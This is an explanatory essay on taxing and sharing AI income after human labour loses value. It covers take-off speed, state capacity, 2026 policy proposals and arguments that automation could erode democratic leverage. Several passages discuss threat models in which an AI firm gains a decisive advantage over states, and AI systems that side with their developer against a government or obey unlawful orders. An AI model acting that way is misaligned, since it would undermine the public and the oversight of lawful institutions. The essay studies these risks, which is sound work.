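# Could AI income be taxed and shared after human labour loses its value? Slow take-off, government capacity and private power

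## What a post-labour redistribution would be, and what it would need

Most adults today live on wages, on the wages of someone in their household, or on pensions and benefits that governments finance largely by taxing wages. In a post-labour economy these sources of income would fail, because machines would do nearly all the work people are now paid for, better or more cheaply, and human work would earn little or nothing. Production would continue, probably at a much higher level, and the income would go to the owners of AI systems, chips, data centres and robots. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether anyone could collect part of this income and share it with everyone else, and whether the arrangement could last. A redistributive regime is the set of rules and institutions that would do this durably.

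### Why wages might lose their place

Over the long run, more machines have meant higher wages, so better machines would not obviously hurt workers. The usual explanation is that capital (equipment, buildings and everything productive besides labour) and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) illustrates this with hammers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, the return on owning one falls, while hands become scarce and their price rises. Owners who accumulate capital faster than everyone else therefore drive down the return on what they own.

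A robot that does a worker's whole job is a substitute for the worker, and a second robot is about as useful as the first. In the production function economists commonly use here, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^θ, where K is capital, L is labour, and θ is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. If the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of assets) starts at 40% and the stock of machines per worker quadruples, the share falls to 25% with θ at −0.5 but rises to 57% with θ at +0.5. In the second case, another quadrupling raises it to 73%, and it approaches 100% as machines per worker continue to increase.

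According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in the developed world has historically stayed between 20 and 40%, because inventions kept enabling each worker to use more equipment. It has lately reached 44% in one measure of American business. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that capital was already a good substitute for labour and that inequality would widen for that reason. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. For the past, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. The review cannot settle whether he will be right about the future, because the machines in its data all needed people to work them.

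In the model of Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the capital share goes to 1 only if AI takes over every essential task. The paper also considers economies in which AI stays a tool or fully takes over only some essential tasks. If it takes over only some, people move into the work that machines still cannot do, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and labour's share recovers after a possibly long period of high inequality. Under full automation, software's share of income fades after what may be a dramatic early surge, because software can be copied cheaply onto any machine that can run it and so becomes plentiful. The income then goes to the owners of compute and robots, which remain scarce.

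On Trammell and Patel's account, it is enough for full automation that each human-made good has a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't shift their spending to the human version as machine output grows cheap. Audiences could still prefer a human violinist to a robot. Whether spending would shift is an open question. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who analyse taxation in a post-labour economy in *Public finance in the age of AI*, concede that demand for some human-produced goods and services may survive extremely capable machines.

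Labour's share of income can also shrink while pay rises. If an economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total pay would still rise by two thirds. A capital share near 1 implies extreme inequality, but it implies mass poverty only if machines also undercut people on price or some people find no buyer for their work at all. The post-labour economy is the case in which at least one of these conditions holds.

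### Who would hold the income

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to 0.75.

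Richer and poorer households hold different kinds of assets, though. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. Company shares are better placed to gain, and the Gini coefficient for their ownership is above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Nobody seems to have measured this Gini directly. Trammell and Patel calculated 0.9 from those group totals by treating holdings as equal within each group, then argued that the real number is probably well above that because holdings within the top 1% are very unequal. Stakes in private start-ups are even more concentrated.

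The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest about 0.95 for a fully automated economy without redistribution, assuming everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The rich tend to save at higher rates and earn higher returns, so the gap could keep widening. The 0.95 figure is an illustration, not a forecast, but the rise in inequality follows from how unequally capital is owned today.

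The outlook between countries is, if anything, worse. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and putting underused labour to work with it. That stops working once labour no longer limits production. A redistribution scheme limited to the countries where the owners live would leave out most of the world's people.

### Ways of passing it on

Three instruments dominate the discussion:

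- A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Governments have run many pilots, but no country has adopted one permanently.
- A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that the state owns. Alaska's pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to finance public services.
- Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI firms. Most versions restrict selling, since people who sold their shares would be back where they started.

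Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank a UBI, a sovereign wealth fund and basic capital by how much control over capital they give citizens. A UBI gives them very little, because owners keep the assets and the state takes part of the proceeds every year. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, which can vote on how firms behave and draw dividends wherever those firms move. Basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens. It also grows with the capital stock, whereas a legislature has to keep raising a cash payment to stop it becoming trivial in a fast-growing economy.

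They also differ in timing. Korinek and Lockwood class wealth funds and basic capital as preparatory measures, to be set up before labour income fades. People who hold a stake early share in the gains if AI proves transformative, and have given up little if it does not.

### What a large transfer would cost

If a country wants to pay out 30% of its national income and raise all of the money by taxing capital income, the tax rate it needs is 30% divided by capital's share of national income.

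| Capital share | Tax rate on capital income | Left to owners, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 75% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 33% | 60% |

At a capital share of 40%, roughly the top of the historical range, a transfer worth 30% of national income takes three quarters of everything that owners earn. At 90% it takes a third, and owners keep 60% of national income, six times the share they keep in the first case. Growth lowers the required tax rate further. If the economy doubles and the transfer stays the same size, it falls to 15% of national income, and at a capital share of 90% a tax of about 17% on owners' income would cover it.

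By the same arithmetic, a government that keeps taxing wages collects less of national income as labour's share falls. A 50% tax on labour income raises 30% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but only 5% when it is 10%. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in general, the most a labour tax can raise as a share of output goes to zero as the capital share goes to one. There would still be income to tax, but it would mostly be capital income, and tax offices now look mainly to wages.

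The table leaves out the state's other spending, which would come on top of the 30%, and its rates assume that owners neither move their capital abroad nor invest less. Trammell and Patel are fairly pessimistic about investment, because once capital accumulation drives growth by itself, a tax that discourages saving slows growth more than it does now. They still expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, partly because nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard, and partly because people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than income from work.

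A tax of a third is not unusual. The harder question is whether anyone could levy it once human labour had lost its value, which depends on how fast AI advances and who holds power while it does.

### Speed, state capacity and the power to dominate

Take-off is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off more likely than a slow one because he expected the effort put into AI to increase greatly once it reached human level, and AI to then contribute a growing share of that effort. The guide records considerable doubt about this argument.

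Later writers used "slow" for a shorter take-off. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's test, under which take-off is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view on which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticises this usage because it leads newcomers to expect far more time than the speaker has in mind.

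The difference matters greatly for tax policy. Bostrom's slow take-off would give a parliament time to pass a law, watch it fail and pass a better one, while Christiano's four-year doubling fits inside a single American presidential term. Both count as slow if "slow" means years to decades and "fast" means days to months, so anyone who claims that governments could cope with a slow take-off should say how long it would last. Cotra's version would at least give some warning, because AI would have to automate the physical side of its own supply chain before progress really accelerated, and people outside the AI companies would see this happening.

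How much a government could do with the time depends on its state capacity. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define this as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, and divide it into extractive, administrative and coercive capacity. Redistribution would need all three, because the state would have to find and tax AI income, keep records good enough to pay everyone, and enforce its demands against owners who refuse. Hanson and Sigman find that the three are strongly related across countries, which suggests that a state weak in one will often be weak in the others. They also distinguish capacity from political choice, and a government that is able to tax AI income may still decide not to.

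A state can enforce a tax only if it is stronger than the people it taxes. It might not be if one of them gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including states. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such a lead depends on the setting, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Cotra argues that it also depends on the speed of take-off. Whoever is six months ahead in AI can probably dictate terms if that puts them centuries ahead in weapons, but probably not if it puts them only six months ahead.

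### The government route and the private route

On the government route, existing states tax AI income or take ownership of part of the capital. Alexander thinks something like this pretty likely in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his account, several AI companies might hold one another in check, so that no coalition of them could overthrow the government, or the government might control enough AI of its own to be safe from them. Ordinary democratic politics would then continue, and voters who tolerate great fortunes today might be less patient with them once the owners no longer did anything. This is one writer's judgement, and it depends on power being spread in one of these ways. The route needs enough time to legislate and build a collection system, a state able to run it, a government that wants to, and owners who cannot block it through the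 courts, by moving their assets or by force.

On the private route, a company or individual that has become more powerful than states sets up the regime instead. The nearest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's old profit cap, which let investors earn up to a hundred times their stake and assigned everything beyond that to a non-profit. Alexander guesses that the surplus might have become a basic income, but admits that the non-profit's exact mission was never clear. OpenAI later announced plans to change the structure. Because OpenAI was subject to American law, regulators could review the change and donors could sue, but neither could hold a company more powerful than the state to such a promise.

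Time matters much less on this route, since a take-off too fast for a legislature to keep up with is also the most likely way for one firm to get so far ahead. The firm would still need capacity, either its own system for identifying and paying everyone or a state's system that it could direct. A decisive strategic advantage would mean that other owners could not stop it. The payments would therefore also depend on whether whoever holds the lead is willing to begin them, and to continue them when nobody could punish a decision to stop.

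## The view that governments can do it if take-off is slow

States already collect taxes, own shares and send money to tens of millions of people. The government route asks them to do more of this and to draw on a different source, so what they would chiefly need is time. If take-off lasts years or decades, the case that they would manage goes like this:

1. In a slow take-off, years pass between the first AI of roughly human ability and the point at which AI does nearly all paid work, and people see the change coming.
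2. During those years several AI companies stay close enough to one another that none can overthrow the state.
3. In a democracy, voters therefore still choose the government when AI income appears, and by then most of them have lost their wages or expect to.
4. Taxing AI income is easier to justify than taxing high incomes is today, and discourages less work.
5. The state passes the necessary laws and enforces them while it is still stronger than the owners.

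It would follow that governments can set up a system of redistribution if take-off is slow. No single writer makes the whole argument, but most of its parts have been published.

### Warning, and a balance between firms

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer an economic alternative to the usual end point for take-off. In their version, take-off ends when AI does almost all economically productive work. A slow take-off would then mean that wages, and the taxes on them, fade over years rather than disappear within a single year.

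They expect concern about AI to spread through society during that time, with at least as much public support for action as climate change has now. The total work on the problem might grow by a factor of hundreds. They were writing about safety research, but it seems fair to extend the argument to tax, since people notice losing a job more easily than a flaw in an AI system's goals. Warning brings attention and expertise, but a tax law also needs a majority. Climate change is an awkward benchmark, because decades of public concern about it have not produced a global carbon tax.

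They argue that a company that develops human-level AI will probably license copies to others, and that a slow take-off gives competitors time to catch up. In the short term, this should preserve "something closer to the existing balance of power" between firms. They do not think this outcome is clearly good overall. A short-term balance would be enough for the argument that governments can tax and share AI income, provided the state acted during that time.

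Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten suggests that the state could stay in place if AI companies reach a stalemate or the government has enough AI of its own. It could also stay in place if many smaller institutions run open-source models, or if the government requires AI systems to obey it over the companies that built them. Alexander does not say that any of this depends on a slow take-off, but a slow take-off makes it more likely that power stays spread among companies and institutions, and it gives officials time to acquire AI and write a rule about whom it obeys.

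However, while a balance between firms stops one company from ruling the rest, rivals can still lobby together for lower taxes. The balance therefore protects the state's existence but does not determine its tax policy, for which the argument relies on voters.

### Why voters might want it

Alexander lists eight ways the future might avoid frozen inequality. He is not optimistic that AI systems will equalise wealth on their own moral judgement, and he doubts that large families will break up fortunes. Government intervention is the one he calls "pretty likely", because he thinks voters would lose patience with idle owners once growth no longer depended on them. He gives no numerical probability or data for this judgement.

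Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, mainly because of incentives. A high tax on top incomes today may discourage people from working hard or founding companies, but this will no longer be a concern once machines do both. Because capital income already seems less deserved than pay, a state could perhaps also equalise it radically without setting a precedent for violating personal rights in general.

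Polling provides some evidence of the grievance. In a King's College London poll from May 2026, 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*). But people can expect an unfair outcome and still vote against a particular tax. Alexander himself notes that powerful politicians and economists have campaigned hard for a wealth tax and kept losing. His forecast therefore depends on public opinion changing once the economy does.

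He also argues, in terms borrowed from Piketty, that wealth will even out in the long run if taxes push r, the rate of return on capital, below g, the growth rate of the economy, because fortunes then shrink relative to the economy. In a fully automated economy this takes more than a high tax. Suppose machines earn 20% a year, owners pay half of that in tax and reinvest the rest, and everyone else spends what they receive. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year. If technology doesn't change, so does the economy, which means g equals the owners' after-tax return and their share of wealth never falls. If the state instead invested a quarter of the tax money for the public, the stock would at first grow by 12.5% a year and the owners' part of it by only 10%. Cash payments could keep everyone comfortable, but evening out wealth would require the public to accumulate assets too. Several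 current proposals aim to do this.

### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, goes furthest. It would impose a one-time tax that companies would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would therefore issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

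The tax would cover any corporation or partnership with gross receipts above $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure such as chips, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also did other business would have to separate it from the AI business, and the state would take half of the AI business only. The tax would still cover a great many companies, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the number of "AI companies" first among the bill's practical problems.

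The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, from which Congress could spend 5% of the market value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at $7 trillion on current valuations, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A payout of that size would be a little over 1% of American national income. For a 5% payout to reach 30% of national income, the fund would have to be worth six times annual national income, and $7 trillion is about a quarter of it. Even the smaller payout is uncertain, because Congress would have to appropriate the money and no payout could require the fund to sell shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies often do not pay.

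For the argument about timing, control may matter more than the money, because it would give the state people inside the companies it was worried about. A commission of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without fear of being sued for it.

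BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, although the broader idea of a public share in AI profits had supporters in the industry and in both parties. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

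A later attempt might have an easier path than most AI legislation. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax bills can pass Congress by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas other bills often need a supermajority in the Senate. Companies also know how to file taxes and governments know how to audit them, so a new tax could start without a new agency. Virginia's legislature has already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Reconciliation is meant for budget matters, though, so a Sanders-style bill might have to drop its provisions for board seats and compulsory break-ups to qualify.

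President Trump also wants a public stake, but a voluntary one. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If the government sold that stake, it would raise about $175 for each American, once. According to Fortune (2026), the White House has not said how much it wants or what it would do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children.

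In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The American Action Forum cites reports that the company could donate some of its shares to start the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other AI companies do the same. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* wondered whether his real aim was to gain political allies or government contracts. Donors decide how much to give, so a fund that depends on donations shows little about whether the state could collect from an owner who refused.

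Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would take contributions from technology firms and spend them on workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. In Faivre and Cen's description, it is closer to a transition fund than to a dividend for everyone.

Byrne, a British MP, would have the government bargain for the public's share. He wants to expand the UK's Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund the government launched in 2026, into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take part of the gains wherever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets had helped create private value. His first example is electricity. Companies such as Microsoft are being offered grid connections as late as 2033, so a government that can connect them sooner could ask for something in return. His purpose also differs from Sanders's. Byrne wants British firms to adopt AI faster and thinks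 people will accept this more readily if they own a piece of it.

The AI company Anthropic has the most cautious plan. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its measures to the American unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would let existing publicly backed investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It would also pay for retraining, for wage insurance (which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job) and for incentives to keep staff.
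- At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance, help the worst-hit sectors and encourage firms to spread job cuts over a longer period.
- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and lasting ways to share the proceeds, possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or some other form of shared ownership.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that taxes on the relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could finance a basic income. He would turn to this only if job losses were large and demand for labour fell permanently. He expects rapid growth to supply the tax base.

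### Acting now or after the jobs have gone

| Proposal | What would set it off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Passage of the law; the tax falls due 90 days later | Senate bill, no progress since referral to committee |
| Trump's public stakes | Agreement with each company | Talks; no published terms |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A donation of shares or a new law | Company proposal |
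| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms; no job-loss trigger | Part of a policy roadmap |
| Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund | Public help for a private AI project | One MP's suggestion |
| Anthropic's basic income or shared ownership | Unprecedented unemployment | Company recommendation |

Only Anthropic's plan makes large-scale sharing wait for job losses, and there are decent reasons to wait. If AI disappoints, a country that had taken half of its leading companies would have accepted the drawbacks for nothing. A government that waits also knows more about who has lost work and how long the loss will last. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence, as of July, that AI had widely disrupted the labour market. This suggests that the condition for Anthropic's final stage is far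 from being met.

However, owners gain before workers are replaced, possibly years before, because share prices rise when investors expect profits. If the Sanders estimate is right, the companies his bill covers were already worth about $14 trillion in June 2026, when there was no sign of mass unemployment. A government that waits for unemployment to rise lets its opponents grow richer in the meantime, and starts collecting just as its revenue from wages begins to fall. Taking shares early avoids this, because the public's holding grows along with everyone else's.

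Acting early is difficult because the argument relies on voters who are angry about losing their wages. Before that happens, Sanders has to win a majority based on a forecast. Afterwards, a majority may be easy to find, but the companies will be stronger. A slow take-off helps only if there is a period when enough people are alarmed and the state can still make owners pay.

One way around this would be to pass the law now and have it take effect later. A statute that raised capital taxes automatically when labour's share of income fell below a set level would not need a vote in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic's stages could serve as a draft for such a law, but at present they are only advice to Congress on what to do when each stage arrives. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. Defenders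 of this view need evidence that legislatures can move faster.

### Before the owners outgrow the state

The argument depends above all on the claim that the state will act before the owners become stronger than it, because after that no parliament could make them pay. Most of the other claims could be somewhat wrong without defeating the argument. If voters are slower to anger than Alexander expects, or the tax raises less than its designers hoped, the regime will arrive later or be less generous, but a later parliament can improve it.

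Governments could act early without starting with a tax. Alexander thinks a campaign for a wealth tax has poor prospects for now, and would rather make sure that the government stays democratic and in charge, so that later voters can decide on the tax. He suggests that officials read the documents in which companies set out how their AI should behave, and check whether it would side with the company or the government in a conflict. If it would side with the company, a polite letter from the White House might be enough to change that today. This would cost far less than half of the AI industry, and it might do more to preserve the government's ability to tax and share AI income later. It would also give more power to whoever runs the government. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself, in which case the state would have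 prevailed over the owners of AI but voters would no longer control it.

Governments might also try to slow take-off. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend doing so whenever there is a chance to influence events. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass and notes that Congress has so far done little to restrain the industry. A pause would allow more time to introduce a tax, but a Congress able to impose a pause on the AI companies could probably have taxed them as well.

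## The view that a slow take-off would not be enough

The case for the government route assumes that people who have lost their wages can still make a government act. Scott Alexander forecast in Astral Codex Ten that voters would do so. He was replying to Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, also known as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for. Laine thinks governments came to treat ordinary people better over the past few centuries partly because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous consumers, and because a strike or a mutiny could cripple it. AI that replaces labour would remove those reasons whether the change took thirty years or three months. People might still have the vote, but a government could ignore them with little risk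 to itself.

### How the threat of revolt won the vote

The historical half of the argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In nineteenth-century Britain, a small propertied elite gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that the elite did so because it feared a revolution and could not have prevented one with money alone.

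In their model, a rich minority holds power and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt destroys part of the economy and leaves the poor to share the rest. It is worth attempting only in some years, and q is the probability that any given year is one of them. In such a year, the elite can offer the poor a transfer, T, equal to the most it can raise in tax before people move their assets out of reach. The poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger passes, so they can expect T now but, on average, only qT in each later year. If they had the vote, they could set the tax themselves and collect T every year.

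Suppose people value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment today. The vote is then worth 20T to the poor. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the elite's promise is worth only 2.9T, and the poor may well prefer to revolt. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth 18.1T, and the elite can probably keep power by paying.

Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why the German elite built a welfare state but kept control until 1919, even though Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe. Britain and France extended the vote, although their workers were less organised. A commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise believable when nobody can punish those who break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used the same idea to explain why bad institutions last, in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu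 and Robinson shared that year.

The British record fits the theory quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866, shortly before the reform of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

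Rival explanations include a change in the elite's values, competition between its factions, and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, and found the American evidence more mixed. The more the change in values mattered, the less automation threatens democracy.

An army of machines that could put down any revolt would reduce q to zero, and an elite in power would then neither pay nor extend the vote. But this does not show that an existing democracy would end. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, on the grounds that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. Their model explains how poor majorities gained power, so applying it to AI requires a further argument about how they would lose it.

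### A vote with no labour behind it

Trammell and Patel credit Garfinkel (2021) with the further argument that industrial work gave economic power to masses of people who could organise, and that once AI takes that power away, they will lose their political power too. Owners would also have more reason to resist taxation. Their taxes in an industrial economy help fund schools that train their workers, but they would get no such benefit in a post-labour economy. The majority would then live on transfers and have good reason to vote for larger ones.

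Strikes show how this leverage works today. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes two recent US strikes. Dockworkers demanded a ban on automated gates and cranes, and won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use text written by AI. Both groups could win because their employers lost money without them. Laine applies the same reasoning to the state, which has to listen when an important industry stops work or part of the army threatens a coup, but would not have to if machines ran the industry and the army.

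The state would also lose its reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. Schools and courts pay for themselves by making people more productive, which raises tax revenue. Parents might still want a human teacher in a post-labour economy, but the state would have no financial reason to employ one. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could also fall behind a rival that let them spend the money on more AI, so even a well-meaning government would feel some pressure to pay less.

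*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments depend on the people who work for them. Officials, judges, police officers and soldiers come from the population they govern and can refuse orders, and even a dictator needs enough of them to obey. If AI systems took over their jobs, a government could do things that its staff would once have stopped.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that redistribution could weaken the public further. Today the state depends on money that citizens earn. If it instead collected AI income and paid it out, citizens would have an income, but they would rely even more on a government that could threaten to cut them off and that they might no longer control.

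These arguments are more convincing about a government's finances than about its elections. A politician who wants to stay in office needs votes whether or not the voters work, so Drago and Laine's second reason remains even if the first disappears. Anyone who claims otherwise has to explain how elections could stop mattering in a country that still holds them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracy arose under an unusual set of conditions that may not last, but a democracy could outlive some of the conditions that produced it.

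### Why slowness might make things worse

The best explanation of how elections might stop mattering involves a gradual process, so it troubles people who put their hopes in a slow take-off. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies grow richer by replacing people with AI, use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and so make it easier to replace more people. A take-off lasting a few weeks would leave no time for this, but one lasting ten years would include several elections, in which the companies' owners could finance campaigns and win over new lawmakers. The public would have the same ten years to respond, but it would be getting poorer relative to the owners.

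There might also be no single event that provokes a response. Drago and Laine expect most large firms to start by hiring fewer junior staff, because this saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. Promotions and departures then empty the lower ranks. Layoffs come later, often during a recession or after a bad quarter, when managers can give another reason for them. People who were never hired have no employer to strike against, and they may take years to realise they share a complaint.

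Meanwhile, most people could be doing well. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before automation is complete. In a milder outcome they describe, people stay fairly wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks. Elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to advise on laws and write them. People might already have lost their leverage by the time they had a serious complaint.

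This argument treats the public as a single body that loses its work all at once, which is least likely when take-off is slow. Office workers might lose their jobs years before electricians and nurses, whose strikes would still be disruptive. If the two groups voted and struck together, they would have both a grievance and the leverage to act on it, and they would have both for longer if take-off were slower. But electricians whose pay was rising might not want to risk it for former accountants.

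*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled with half of all jobs automated, for example, the other half of the workforce could still use its bargaining power.

These authors still think that time can help. Laine calls democracy the best thing in the public's favour and wants people to secure the state's goodwill while they still have leverage, although he notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Drago and Laine expect a fairly gradual take-off, held back by robotics, and reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel see no hope of keeping labour indispensable for ever by steering technology. Drago and Laine's plan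 might still delay the loss of leverage by some years, which would be valuable if a parliament used the time.

Universal basic capital is another possible substitute for labour, but *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people probably could not live off capital by default, even in a slow take-off. They would have to keep control of their capital in a competitive AI economy while contributing little or nothing to it. Shares would therefore need to be designed to give people lasting control over them.

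### What happens when a state does not need its taxpayers

Some governments already get most of their revenue from income that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is an oil exporter. Drago and Laine give corporate taxes as 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

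They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and slower growth than others. Researchers dispute how strong this tendency is and whether resources cause it. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked petroleum to the outbreak of civil and other violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

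Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reject the political part of this. They argue that comparing oil states with other states is misleading because the two groups differ in history, culture and many other ways, so they looked at how each country changed as its resource income changed. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no evidence that resources had held democracy back. Andersen and Ross continued the dispute in a reply.

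Cause and effect may also run the other way. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions and faster growth. In their view, conflict and bad government make countries dependent on resources. This is plausible because few people would build a factory in a country at war, but an oil company might still drill there.

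Even if Ross is right that oil helps dictatorships last longer, that doesn't show that it makes democracies collapse. The most relevant study for a rich democracy facing automation is Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine cite. In it, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This evidence favours the government route, at least in countries that resemble Norway when the AI income arrives.

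But Norwegians went on working after they found oil. They still paid income tax, ran the ministries and served in the army, so the state needed them in nearly every way it had before. Oil states can show what happens when a government depends less on its people for taxes, but not what would happen if it also stopped needing them as workers and soldiers.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s.

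| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

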